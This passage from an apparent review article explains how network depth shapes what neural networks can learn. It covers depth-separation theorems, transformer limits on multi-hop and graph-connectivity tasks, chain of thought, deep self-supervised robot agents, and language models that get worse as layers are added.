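A follow-up, *Deep Learning of Compositional Targets with Hierarchical Spectral Methods* (Tabanelli, Dandi and colleagues, 2026), replaces gradient training with an explicit calculation for each layer. For a target that composes two quadratic functions, the number of samples this method is predicted to need grows as d^(2+ε), compared with d^4 for kernel methods. The prediction depends on an unproved step in recovering the first layer's features, but it agrees with simulations using 80 to 140 inputs.

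### A fixed number of layers against a growing number

Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both sides of a comparison for networks of many layers. Their target is the deep quadratic function, whose d inputs are each +1 or −1. It multiplies the inputs in pairs, multiplies the pairs to get products of four, and continues until one product contains every input. The number of levels is log₂ d, so 1,024 inputs give ten levels and about a million give twenty. With eight inputs, the function is

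f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ]

Over random inputs, each product is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and no two products are correlated. The variance of f is therefore the sum of the squared coefficients. The four pairs contribute 4 × 1/12, the two products of four contribute 2 × 1/6, and the product of eight contributes 1/3, so each level accounts for one third of the variance.

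The deep learner finds these products from the bottom up. Each layer takes the original inputs and the products already found, and lists every product of at most two of them. Training goes through the list and adjusts one weight at a time by gradient descent while the others stay fixed, a method called coordinate descent. It then sets small weights to zero and passes the remaining products to the next layer. If the same product appears twice on the list, the first entry gets almost the whole coefficient and the second gets a weight small enough to discard.

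With eight inputs, the first layer's list has 37 entries: a constant, the eight inputs and their 28 pairs. The layer keeps four of the pairs. The second layer's list has 79 entries, and the layer finds both products of four inputs. The third layer's list has 106 entries, and the layer finds the product of all eight. This saves little, since eight inputs have only 256 possible products. But with 1,024 inputs, the list never exceeds about 2.1 million entries, while there are about 10^308 possible products.

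How sudden the improvement looks depends on the scoring and the coefficients. The figures in the table hold if each layer fits its coefficients perfectly. The table also includes a modified target with the same products, but with 1% of the variance in the pairs, 1% in the products of four and 98% in the product of eight. Ren, Wang and Lee do not report these figures, which come from a separate calculation based on the function's definition.

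| Layers | Variance explained, equal thirds | Variance explained, modified target | Eightfold product recovered | Answers within 0.1 of the truth, either target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1% | no | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 2% | no | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | yes | 100% |

When the three terms have equal weight, the network improves by the same amount at every layer, but a test of the eightfold product alone shows no improvement until the third layer. A test that counts only answers within 0.1 of the correct value also shows none until then, because without the eightfold product the network is off by 0.58 on every input. With 1,024 input variables, a network learning the original function would improve in ten steps of 10%.

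The modified target produces a jump even in the continuous metric. It still meets the conditions of the learning theorem, although its smaller coefficients greatly increase the number of examples the guarantee requires. The even steps in the original function therefore come from the coefficients that Ren, Wang and Lee chose, and learning in layers doesn't always produce gradual progress.

### Why a fixed number of layers fails

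Under the paper's conditions, a network with a fixed number of layers has a root-mean-square error of at least 1/4 once d is large enough, on a target whose root-mean-square size is 1. This lower bound doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows, unlike the one of order 1/d⁴ in Safran and Lee's first theorem.

A smooth unit behaves almost like a polynomial over the range of values it usually receives, so Ren, Wang and Lee replace every unit with a polynomial, which makes the whole network a polynomial. The degrees multiply from layer to layer, but for a fixed number of layers the total is only a power of log d, which is far below √d when d is large. At least a third of the target's variance lies in products of √d or more inputs. These products don't correlate with any polynomial of lower degree, so the network misses nearly all of that variance.

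The difficulty is that a polynomial approximation can become huge outside the range it was designed for. Ren, Wang and Lee choose the ranges from the last layer backward, making them wider in earlier layers. Inputs then leave their ranges so rarely that the resulting errors barely affect the average.

The units have to be very smooth for this to work. Common choices such as tanh, sigmoid and GELU are smooth enough, but ReLU is not, because it has a corner at zero. The weights also have to be small, so that each layer's weight matrix lengthens a vector by no more than a limited factor. For two hidden layers, that factor can't grow faster than d^(1/4096), so in practice it is a constant.

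The theorem depends on its limit on the weights. In the paper's construction, a single cosine unit multiplies any set of ±1 inputs by giving each a weight of π/2. If K of the inputs are −1, a suitable shift makes the unit's output cos(πK), which is +1 when K is even and −1 when K is odd. One hidden layer of d − 1 such units can therefore represent the whole deep quadratic exactly. The cosine units are smooth enough for the theorem, but the weights for the largest product have a combined length of (π/2)√d, which exceeds the limit. The theorem rules out networks that have both few layers and small weights, but it leaves open whether training could find the large weights.

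The deep network doesn't need them. Ren, Wang and Lee show how to convert the trained learner into a network of log₂ d + 3 layers that meets every condition of the lower bound except the fixed depth.

### How many inputs the theorem needs

The lower bound holds for "sufficiently large d", but Ren, Wang and Lee don't say how large. Their formula for the degree of the polynomial allows an estimate. For two hidden layers, with all constants set to 1, the degree is at most (log d)^60, using natural logarithms. This falls below √d only when log d exceeds about 802, which means more than roughly 10^349 inputs.

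The estimate above and those that follow are calculated from the paper's formulas and do not appear in the paper. The estimate above is far too pessimistic, in large part because of generous rounding at the end of the proof. The intermediate steps give a degree of (log d)^11 and a threshold near 10^44.

A more direct argument lowers the threshold to about 110,000. It uses a function's sensitivity to flipping single inputs. To calculate this, the squared change in the output from flipping one input is averaged over random inputs, and the averages for all d inputs are added and divided by four. The sensitivity also equals the sum, over all the products in the function, of each product's share of the variance times its number of inputs. For two hidden layers with constants of 1, a lemma in the paper limits the sensitivity to 36, so the network can have at most 36/√d of variance in products of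 √d or more inputs. The deep quadratic's sensitivity is about 2d/log₂ d, which for large d is much too high for the network to imitate.

Even this threshold depends heavily on the limits. If each weight matrix may double a vector's length, the same argument needs about 50 billion inputs. With the original constants and three hidden layers, it needs about 270 million. The theorem is therefore a solid result about growth rates, but it does not identify a depth at which a network with 1,024 inputs would suddenly succeed.

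The learning guarantee is just as loose. Its number of training examples grows as d^10 times logarithmic factors. For eight binary inputs, the formula gives more than 40 billion examples, again before constants, although there are only 256 possible input combinations. The authors leave standard architectures and training all layers together to future work.

### Whether a learnable ability leaves a trace in shallower networks

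The deep quadratic is consistent with the 2021 result of Malach and colleagues, that gradient descent on a deep network barely makes progress if three-layer networks cannot even weakly approximate the target. Shallow networks with small weights can approximate the deep quadratic weakly, though not well. One hidden layer can compute all the pairs, which carry 1/log₂ d of the variance, or 10% for 1,024 inputs and 5% for a million. Gradient descent can learn these simple terms first, and each level it learns makes the next one learnable.

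The intermediate levels also matter. If the eight-input function had pairs and an eightfold product but no products of four, a learner that combines two features at a time would stop after the pairs. It would have to combine four pairs at once to reach the eightfold product. For larger gaps, the list of candidates grows too quickly for the method to be practical.

The 2021 theorem supports the claim that any ability a deep network can learn must leave some trace in shallower ones, but only under certain conditions. Those conditions don't formally cover even the deep quadratic, because the quadratic's number of inputs grows. The hierarchical results add examples in which a trace helps learning, but they don't prove that learning always requires one.

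A trace can be very small when it does exist. A one-layer learner explains 1% of the variance of the modified target above, so its output has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. Distinguishing that from zero takes about 400 test items, compared with about a dozen for the version with equal thirds. Both numbers are manageable if the tester compares raw outputs with the true values. If the test counts only answers within 0.1 of the truth, or measures only the eightfold product, the one-layer learner scores zero however many items the test contains.

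In the random hierarchy model, the trace shrinks quickly as levels are added. For m = 4, a single bottom-level block shifts the label probabilities by about 1/16 when the grammar has four levels and by about 1/256 when it has eight. If a network using only this block beat random guessing among four labels by the same margin, a tester would need roughly 200 items to notice the improvement in the first case and 49,000 in the second. The trace doubles with each level that the network decodes, so accuracy would tend to rise slowly over the first layers and fastest near the top.

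Detecting a trace of a target also doesn't predict whether a deeper network can learn the rest. Suppose two targets on 1,024 inputs both have 1% of their variance in the same pairs. In the first, the remaining variance lies in products of four, eight and so on up to the full product, and the deep learner can learn all of it. In the second, it lies in a parity, a single product of 512 unknown inputs, which Ren, Wang and Lee note that certain gradient-based methods cannot learn efficiently. A one-layer learner would get the same score on both targets, so a developer could not use that score to determine which one a deeper network could master.

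## Depth limits of transformers on multi-step problems

The targets in the proofs above take a fixed number of inputs, whereas a language model takes a text of any length up to some maximum. Answering a question about that text may require combining several facts in order. For example, if Ann reports to Bo, Bo reports to Cy and Cy reports to Di, finding the person three levels above Ann takes three steps. Theorists have worked out how many such steps a transformer can take before it answers, and small trained networks match the theory fairly closely.

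A transformer keeps a separate list of numbers for each token in the text. In each layer, an operation called attention compares each position's list with those at other positions and takes in a weighted average of information from the best matches. The layer then transforms the result at each position separately. In most language models, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats layers as rounds of communication. The model's width limits how much each message can hold, and its depth sets the number of rounds.

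The survey also states that a chain of n steps needs n layers, because each layer carries information only one hop along the chain. This overestimates the number of layers needed, because all positions communicate at the same time.

### Reach that doubles with each layer

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a task called k-hop induction. One hop starts from a letter in a string, finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the same letter, and moves to the letter just after it. The task is to make k hops in a row. Take the string

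b a e b c a b e b d e a

and start from the final a. The previous a is the sixth letter, and a b follows it, so the answer for one hop is b. The b before that one is the fourth letter, and a c follows it, so the answer for two hops is c. The string has no earlier c, so a third hop has no answer.

A transformer can do this in far fewer than k layers. In Sanford and colleagues' construction, the first layer copies to each position the letter before it. In the second layer, each position finds the latest place where the copied letter equals its own, which is where one hop leads. In the third layer, it reads the next hop already stored at that place, which gives it the result of two hops. Each later layer doubles the number of hops, to four and then eight. The construction needs log₂ k + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down, and its width does not grow with k.

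The proof that transformers with far fewer than log k layers cannot solve k-hop induction depends on an unproved conjecture about parallel computing. The conjecture concerns many machines, each with a small memory, that exchange messages in rounds. It is that the number of rounds they need to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points grows at least in proportion to log N. Sanford and colleagues show that such machines can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to its number of layers, so a transformer that solved k-hop induction in far fewer than log k layers would contradict the conjecture. The result applies when k grows as a power of the string's length, up to its square root, and when the network's width multiplied by its number of attention units per layer stays well below k.

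They also trained networks with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens with an alphabet of four letters. Each network saw 3.2 million fresh examples in which k varied at random from 0 to 16. The narrower set of networks, with a width of 128, gave these results:

| Layers | Parameters | Most hops the construction allows | Most hops with small error after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413,440 | 1 | 1 |
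| 3 | 611,712 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 809,984 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 1,008,256 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 1,206,528 | 31 | 16 (the most tested) |

The three-layer network had an error of at most 1% on one and two hops, but its error rose rapidly with more hops. The two-layer network got at least 10% of the answers wrong on anything longer than one hop. Sanford and colleagues examined which positions the six-layer network read from in each layer and found a close match with the doubling construction.

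The networks with two, three and four layers reached one, two and four hops respectively, so anyone who measured this could have predicted that five layers would reach eight. On a test of eight hops alone, the three smaller networks would do badly and the five-layer network would do well, and a tester might conclude that the fifth layer brought a new ability without warning.

Doubling both the width, to 256, and the number of attention units improved the results about as much as adding one layer, but it required more parameters. A four-layer network of the larger width has 3.2 million parameters, while a five-layer network of the smaller width has 1 million. Sanford and colleagues warn that the benefit of width probably depends on the short strings and small alphabet. Even the narrower networks had a width greater than the length of the string, so the lower bound does not apply to them. This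 may explain why shallow networks had some success on problems that were expected to be too hard for them.

### How the order of the facts changes the limit

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, offer another explanation for that partial success. Each of their problems lists facts such as 1→2 and 2→3 in some order, and the model must find the number reached from a given start after a fixed number of steps. They assume simple rules for which positions can exchange information, and calculate how many steps along the chain information can reach the last position from after L attention layers. This is at least 2^(L−1) − 1 steps however the facts are ordered, the same as in Sanford and colleagues' construction. With a favourable order it can be as many as (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, because a position can sometimes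 collect information from two others at once and extend its stretch of the chain at both ends.

For three layers, the two formulas give three and four steps. Tian and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer that solved three-step problems perfectly. It scored 46.1% on four steps and 25.1% on five, on test problems made of pairs that had not appeared in training.

The 46.1% score averages two very different results. According to the theory, three layers are enough for four steps if the third fact appears after both the second and the fourth. The network solved about 90% of those problems and only about 20% of the others. If the facts come in random order, a third of the problems have the favourable arrangement, so the average should be about 43%, close to the reported score. The network had nearly mastered one kind of problem and was mostly guessing on the other, which a tester who saw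 only the average might mistake for half-learned four-step reasoning.

### Graph connectivity

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. The connectivity problem is to decide whether a path leads from one given vertex to another. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this problem for graphs of every size, even if its width grows as a power of the number of vertices. Merrill and Sabharwal (*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, 2025) prove that a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of vertices is enough.

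Their construction also works by doubling. It starts with a table of the pairs of vertices joined by an edge, then finds the pairs joined by a path of at most two edges, four edges, eight edges and so on. Each doubling takes two layers. The first checks, for every pair and every midpoint, whether both halves of the path exist, and the second checks whether any midpoint worked. Another 18 layers do the preparation and read out the answer. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that some transformer with d layers solves the problem on every graph with at most 2^((d−20)/2) vertices, which is 1,024 vertices for 40 layers and 2,048 for 42.

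These are guarantees that suitable weights exist, not measured limits. A 40-layer network may still succeed at 1,025 vertices, because the formula rounds conservatively. The more exact count in the paper's introduction implies 2,048 vertices at 40 layers. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a 40-layer language model has learned to solve connectivity. The construction needs blank tokens as workspace, and their number is the cube of the number of vertices, which is more than a billion for 1,024 vertices. It also uses some attention units that read from later positions, which most language models lack.

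To see what training finds, Merrill and Sabharwal used a different task of the same general kind. The input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, and at every token the network has to output the combined effect of all the rearrangements so far. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, and recorded the furthest position at which each network was still at least 95% accurate. Taking the best of several training runs at each depth, they found that the number of layers d and the length n roughly followed the line

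d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

On this line, a 6-layer model can handle about 23 rearrangements and a 24-layer model about 310. Doubling the length takes nearly five more layers, slightly more than the four required by the paper's construction for this task. Because the line is based only on the best runs, it shows what training can achieve at each depth, not what a typical run achieves.

They also varied the width while keeping the depth at six layers. Each doubling of the width added about 7 rearrangements. According to the two fitted lines, going from a width of 512 to 1,024 helped about as much as adding two layers. But each further doubling adds the same 7, while each extra layer multiplies the length by about 1.15, so reaching 310 rearrangements by width alone would take a width of about 2^49. Sanford and colleagues' equivalence between one layer and one doubling of width is therefore specific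 to their task and sizes.

### When training finds a shortcut instead

A network deep enough to solve a problem may still learn something other than the solution. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained standard two-layer transformers on a billion random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks scored almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind, where a graph counted as correct only if the answer was right for every pair of vertices. The score fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, and on graphs made of two separate groups of ten in which every vertex was joined to all the others in its group.

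To find out why, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which each layer appends its output to the list of numbers at each position, without overwriting earlier results. Each position represents one vertex and starts with a list of that vertex's neighbours. They prove that L layers can solve connectivity on every graph with diameter at most 3^L, where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two connected vertices.

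Each layer can triple a position's reach because attention compares two positions' lists of vertices and then copies one of them. Suppose every position lists all vertices within distance r of its own. Two lists share an entry if their positions' vertices are up to 2r apart, and copying the other list adds another r, for a total of 3r. Starting from r = 1, one layer therefore reaches distance 3, two reach 9 and three reach 27. Ye and colleagues also prove that, if no weight is negative, a network with L layers must fail on some graph with a diameter of 3^L + 1.

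The trained networks' limits matched the theory's predictions, even though training allowed negative weights. Simplified transformers with two layers were more than 99% accurate on pairs of vertices up to distance 9, and those with three layers were equally accurate up to distance 27. Both were unreliable at greater distances. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9.

By this count, seven layers would be enough for any graph with 1,024 vertices, compared with 40 in Merrill and Sabharwal's guarantee. Unlike their design, the seven-layer network would need no blank tokens, but it would store about 260,000 numbers for each vertex by its last layer. The number of layers a problem requires thus depends a good deal on the input format and on how much each position can store.

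The two chains have a diameter of 9, so two layers are enough to handle them. The network failed on them because it had learned to rely on a shortcut, classifying two vertices as connected if both have many neighbours. This works well on random graphs but fails on the two groups of ten, where half of the pairs have no path between them even though every vertex has nine neighbours.

Ye and colleagues trace the shortcut to training graphs whose diameter is too large for the network to handle. On a connected graph of this kind, the general algorithm leaves the most distant pairs unlinked, and the shortcut lowers the loss by marking them as connected. On disconnected graphs within the network's limit, the shortcut raises the loss by wrongly linking separate parts. Which effect is stronger depends on the mix of graphs in the training data. When Ye and colleagues removed all graphs with a diameter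 above 9 from the training data, a standard two-layer transformer learned to handle the two chains, and its results on the two groups of ten also improved. In the simplified networks, a small share of graphs beyond the limit did no harm.

Training can also fail if too many hard examples are removed. A one-layer network can reach distance 3, but it did not learn to when its training graphs had diameters of at most 2. Ye and colleagues report that deeper standard transformers trained on the original random graphs also failed on the chains and groups, and a lack of hard examples may be the reason. A network that reaches distance 27 can't have failed because of graphs beyond its reach, since a graph with 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19. But it would have seen no examples near the limit of its reach.

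The almost perfect score came from a test that was fair by the usual standard, with new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. A handful of graphs designed to distinguish the shortcut from the real algorithm exposed it, but more examples from the same source would not have done so.

### Written steps in place of layers

All these limits apply to a model that answers immediately. When a model writes out a chain of thought, each token it writes becomes part of its input, and it runs through all its layers again to produce the next one. A 40-layer network that writes 100 tokens before its answer has applied 4,040 layers in sequence by the time the answer appears. The written text carries intermediate results from one pass to the next.

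A one-layer transformer can solve k-hop induction if it writes a number of steps proportional to k. Sanford and colleagues also prove that a one-layer transformer needs at least k written tokens, but the proof applies only when the network's width, multiplied by its number of attention heads and its bits of precision, is below about the string's length divided by k^6. For 16 hops, k^6 is about 17 million, so, ignoring constants, the proof covers only strings much longer than 17 million tokens. Yuan and colleagues cite a more general result, that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can imitate any logical circuit with T elementary operations if it writes T steps. The limit on what the model can compute then comes from how much it may write instead of from its depth.

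Problems that allow doubling still need fewer layers than written steps. Sixteen hops take six layers in a single pass, while a small one-layer network has to write at least 16 tokens if the string is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal show that this difference persists as problems grow. If the number of written steps grows only as the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within the class of problems it could solve without writing, which probably excludes graph connectivity. A transformer can solve graph connectivity if its number of layers grows at that same rate.

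Chain of thought also helps when the facts come from the model's memory instead of the prompt. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) consider questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?". In their model, the list of numbers that represents each person at the input can store facts such as that person's mother, wife and employer, and one layer is enough to pick out the relevant one. But if the model has to answer without chain of thought, it never receives the wife's list as input, so it has to get her mother's identity from somewhere else.

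One solution is to store a table of all the facts in the network's layers, but their width then grows with the number of people times the number of relations. Another is to store the answers to every possible chain of questions in each person's list. With ten relations, a four-step question has 10,000 possible forms, so each list becomes very large. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that some growth of this kind is unavoidable, however many layers the network has. If the model can write down the wife's name, it can use her list at the next pass, and a single layer can answer questions with any number of steps. The list then needs to grow only slightly as the chain gets longer.

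These results show that suitable weights exist, but a real model still has to learn which steps to write, and mistakes can accumulate across steps. At 99% accuracy per step, a chain of 100 independent steps without corrections is right about 37% of the time. Chain of thought thus removes a fixed barrier, but accuracy may still decline gradually as the chain gets longer. Better training can reduce this decline without adding layers.

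### Choosing the length of the problem and the room to write

Merrill and Sabharwal's fitted line shows how much the apparent effect of depth depends on the length of the test problems. The table gives the line's predictions for two tests, where passing means at least 95% accuracy at the last position.

| Layers | Longest sequence solved | Test with 20 rearrangements | Test with 150 rearrangements |
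|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23 | pass | fail |
| 12 | 55 | pass | fail |
| 18 | 130 | pass | fail |
| 21 | 200 | pass | pass |
| 24 | 310 | pass | pass |

All the networks look equally good on the test with 20 rearrangements, so it doesn't show where each one fails. On the test with 150, an ability seems to appear suddenly between 18 and 21 layers. Recording the longest sequence each network solves would show steady growth with depth from the start. This is easy when a task's length is adjustable, since the tester can generate longer problems until the network fails. It is harder with questions written by people, which may have no clear number of steps.

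A developer who extrapolates from such results also needs to know whether the larger network uses its extra layers in the same way. Experiments on trained language models address this question more directly.

Whether the model may write before answering can matter more than any of these differences in depth. A test that requires an immediate answer measures how far the model can get in one pass, which is the right measurement if the product will also answer immediately. If users can let the model reason first, the test may miss something the model will do in use. A tight limit on the length of the reasoning can have the same effect. For example, a network that needs to write a token for every hop will fail a 16-hop problem if it may write only 10 tokens. Testers of frontier models also have to decide how much reasoning to allow, along with many other settings, such as which tools the model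 can use and how many attempts it gets.

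## Experiments that add layers to trained networks

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained networks with 4 to 1,024 layers to control simulated robots. Such networks usually have two to five layers. Performance often made a large jump at one particular depth, which they call the critical depth, and the robots began to move in different ways. In experiments on language models, adding layers has had much smaller effects and has sometimes made the models worse.

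### Robots that learn to reach a goal

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by acting and observing what happens. Most methods give it a reward, a number that indicates how well it is doing. Wang and colleagues used contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the agent gets only a goal, such as a position in a maze, and learns to reach goals from recordings of its own attempts.

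The agent's critic learns to judge whether an action leads towards a goal. It has two networks. One converts the robot's current situation and a possible action into a list of 64 numbers, and the other converts a goal into a list of the same length. For a moment in a recorded attempt, training adjusts both networks so that the list for that moment's situation and action is closer to the list for a situation the robot reached later in the same attempt than to the lists for situations from other attempts. A separate network, the actor, learns to choose actions whose lists are close to the goal's. The method is self-supervised because all the right answers come from the recordings.

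The study covers ten tasks. A robot arm moves objects in three of them, a four-legged robot called the ant crosses mazes in four, and a humanoid walks to a target in three, two of which have walls. Each attempt lasts 1,000 time steps, and the score is the number of those steps the robot spends near the goal. Wang and colleagues built the networks from blocks of four layers, with each block adding its output to its input. They gave the actor and both critic networks the same depth.

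| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Ratio | Added steps near the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm Push Easy | 308 | 762 | 2.5 | 454 |
| Arm Push Hard | 171 | 410 | 2.4 | 239 |
| Arm Binpick Hard | 38 | 219 | 5.7 | 181 |
| Ant Hardest Maze | 215 | 387 | 1.8 | 172 |
| Ant Big Maze | 61 | 441 | 7.3 | 380 |
| Ant U4-Maze | 11.4 | 286 | 25 | 275 |
| Ant U5-Maze | 0.97 | 61 | 63 | 60 |
| Humanoid | 12.6 | 649 | 52 | 636 |
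| Humanoid U-Maze | 3.2 | 159 | 50 | 156 |
| Humanoid Big Maze | 0.06 | 59 | 1,051 | 59 |

The paper summarises these gains as 2 to 5 times in manipulation and over 50 times in humanoid tasks. These ratios can mislead because several starting scores are close to zero. Humanoid Big Maze has by far the largest ratio, yet the 64-layer agent spends only 6% of its time near the goal. Arm Push Easy has a ratio of just 2.5 but gains 454 steps. Humanoid, on open ground, has a large gain in both ratio and steps.

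The critical depth was 8 layers in Ant Big Maze and 64 in Humanoid U-Maze. On open ground, the 4-layer humanoid fell over or threw itself at the target, while the 16-layer one walked there upright. In the U-Maze, a wall stands between the humanoid and its goal. Wang and colleagues illustrate a 64-layer agent that collapsed while trying to get round the wall. At 256 layers, some agents vaulted over it and others sat on top and wriggled across. Scores in this maze kept improving up to 1,024 layers, but only the critic was that deep, and the actor stayed at 512 because its training had become unstable. Training took about 3 hours with 4 layers and 134 hours with 1,024.

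Extra width helped much less than extra depth. With 256 units per layer, an 8-layer network outperformed every 4-layer network in the three tasks compared, including those with 2,048 units per layer. The number of parameters grows roughly quadratically with width and linearly with depth, not the reverse as the paper states, because two adjacent layers of w units have about w² weights between them. The paper's own counts fit this better: about 35 million parameters for 4 layers of 2,048 units, and 2 million for 32 layers of 256. By the w² rule, the winning 8-layer network had about one thirty-second as many weights between its layers as the widest 4-layer one, so its advantage can't come from having more parameters.

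### Whether the robots' ability jumped

The main experiment doubled the depth each time, from 4 to 64 layers, so it has the same sampling problem as the invented puzzle experiment at the start. This doesn't affect the jump in Ant Big Maze, which occurred between 4 and 8 layers, because depth increases in blocks of four and no depth was skipped. But the rise in Humanoid U-Maze occurred between 32 and 64 layers, and it could be spread over the seven depths in between that Wang and colleagues did not report.

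The score can also make steady progress look like a jump, because a robot that gets closer to the goal without reaching it scores nothing. Suppose a robot needs 1,200 steps to cross a maze and stays at the goal once it arrives, and each doubling of the network's depth cuts its travel time by 20%. Its travel times would be 1,200, 960, 768 and 614 steps, and its scores would be 0, 40, 232 and 386. The third network would seem to have an ability that the first lacked, even though each doubling reduced travel time by the same proportion.

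In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) show that a test can miss the effect of depth if it measures only how long a robot stays at its goal. They trained agents on the same group of tasks with a critic that predicts when the robot will reach the goal but, in its basic form, gives the agent no reason to stay there. As depth rose from 4 to 32 layers, the share of attempts in which the humanoid touched the goal at least once rose from below 40% to 100%. Its time near the goal stayed negligible at every depth, because it lunged at the target and fell.

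The change from falling to walking is better evidence of a new ability than the score alone, because the robot moves differently. But pictures of robots at a few network depths can't show whether the new movement developed gradually between those depths.

The number of training runs is small but enough to detect the largest differences. Wang and colleagues ran each setting of their main comparison five times and most other settings three times. On Humanoid, the standard errors are 1.3 for 4 layers and 19 for 64 layers, which are small compared with the gain of 636. The Humanoid Big Maze result is less certain, with a score of 59 and a standard error of 21.

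Deeper agents may also learn faster. In one comparison, a 16-layer agent needed about 17% more training than a 32-layer one to reach a score of 400, and a 4-layer agent never reached it. An experimenter who stopped training after the 32-layer agent reached 400 but before the 16-layer agent did could mistake the 16-layer agent's slower learning for an inability to reach that score.

### Better networks collect better data

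The agents in these experiments learn from their own attempts, so a better agent also gets better data. A humanoid that always falls near the start never collects data on standing at the goal. If a slightly deeper network sometimes reaches the goal, it gets examples that help it do so more often, so a small advantage can grow during training.

Wang and colleagues trained three networks at once to separate depth's effect on collecting data from its effect on learning from that data. One network, the collector, controlled the robot and recorded its attempts. A deep learner and a shallow learner trained only on those recordings. When the collector was deep (32 layers, for example), the deep learner did much better than the shallow one in all three tasks tested. Both learners had the same data, so the shallow learner's worse result came from its own limits. When the collector was shallow (4 layers,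 for example), both learners did badly.

The jump in the main experiment therefore combines at least two effects. Extra layers help a network learn more from good data, and they help it collect good data. The experiment compared only one deep learner with one shallow one, so it doesn't show whether the first effect alone would be sudden. Training learners of many depths on recordings from the same deep collector would show this.

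Results with fixed data suggest that the feedback matters. When the agent had to learn from existing recordings, Wang and colleagues found little evidence that depth helped their method. Between 4 and 64 layers, performance fell drastically on two of the three tasks and improved slightly on the other. These were different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but the results do show that contrastive learning doesn't always benefit from more layers.

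Another experiment suggests that deeper agents learned something more general than a set of routes. Wang and colleagues trained the ant on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on more distant goals. The 4-layer agent reached only the nearest of these, 4 units away. The 16-layer agent did moderately well, and the 64-layer agent sometimes reached the furthest, which required combining short journeys it had practised into a longer one. The improvement with depth looks more gradual here than in the headline scores because the goals vary in difficulty.

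### The critical depth changes with the training method

Later work shows that the critical depth changes with the training method, so the task alone does not determine it. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed their critic so that the robot had to stay at the goal for several steps in a row. With this version, an arm with 4-layer networks scored about 800 on Arm Push Easy, which contrastive learning needed 16 layers to match. Their humanoid began to succeed at 8 layers and scored almost 600 at 32. The method also produced a jump between 4 and 8 layers on Arm Binpick Hard.

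Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues got most of their contrastive-learning results from Wang and colleagues, so their comparison is not an independent replication of the original study. However, they did retrain both methods on enlarged versions of Ant Big Maze. In a maze four times the usual size, the contrastive agent succeeded less than 30% of the time and the new one more than 80%, although both had 32 layers.

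*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) compares ordinary contrastive learning with a version that learns from sequences of three actions, in a separate set of runs with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. On Ant Hardest Maze, a 2-layer network trained on sequences did about as well as a 16-layer network trained in the ordinary way, and the advantage of training on sequences was roughly constant across depths. On Humanoid, the advantage persisted as depth increased, so the new training added to the benefit of extra layers.

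Similarly, in the original study, the 64-layer contrastive agents did not outperform soft actor-critic, a standard method that learns from rewards, in either humanoid maze. Soft actor-critic used networks of ordinary size and gained nothing from more than 4 layers. The 50-fold and 1,051-fold gains in those mazes therefore brought contrastive learning roughly level with what a much shallower network could already do. They show a jump for one training method, but they don't show that the ability required 64 layers.

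### When more layers make a language model worse

Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, trained 30 transformers of different shapes on web text. They also use the term critical depth, but for the number of layers beyond which adding more raises the loss. Their networks with a width of 512 gave these results:

| Layers | Parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58 million | 3.945 |
| 4 | 64 million | 3.793 |
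| 8 | 77 million | 3.543 |
| 12 | 90 million | 3.473 |
| 16 | 102 million | 3.435 |
| 24 | 127 million | 3.468 |
| 32 | 153 million | 3.441 |

The 24-layer model had 25% more parameters than the 16-layer one, but its loss was 0.033 higher, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 3% lower on average. The table shows no jumps like the robots'. The first three doublings of depth lowered the loss by 0.15, 0.25 and 0.11, and the last, from 16 to 32 layers, left it almost unchanged.

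Fahim and Karim attribute the harm to weak training signals. During training, a signal passed backward from the output determines how each layer changes. In their measurements, this signal shrank as it passed through more layers, so the earliest layers of a very deep network would learn little. The signal lasted longer in wider networks.

The evidence for a turning point at 16 layers is weak, because it rests on one training run per network. Other results in the set are irregular by more than 0.033. With 8 layers, widening the network from 512 to 1,024 units lowered the loss by 0.14, and widening it again to 1,536 lowered it by 0.31. With 16 layers, the first widening lowered the loss by 0.31 and the second by 0.08. Every network also had the same learning rate (the size of each training step), and a deeper network might have done better with a different one.

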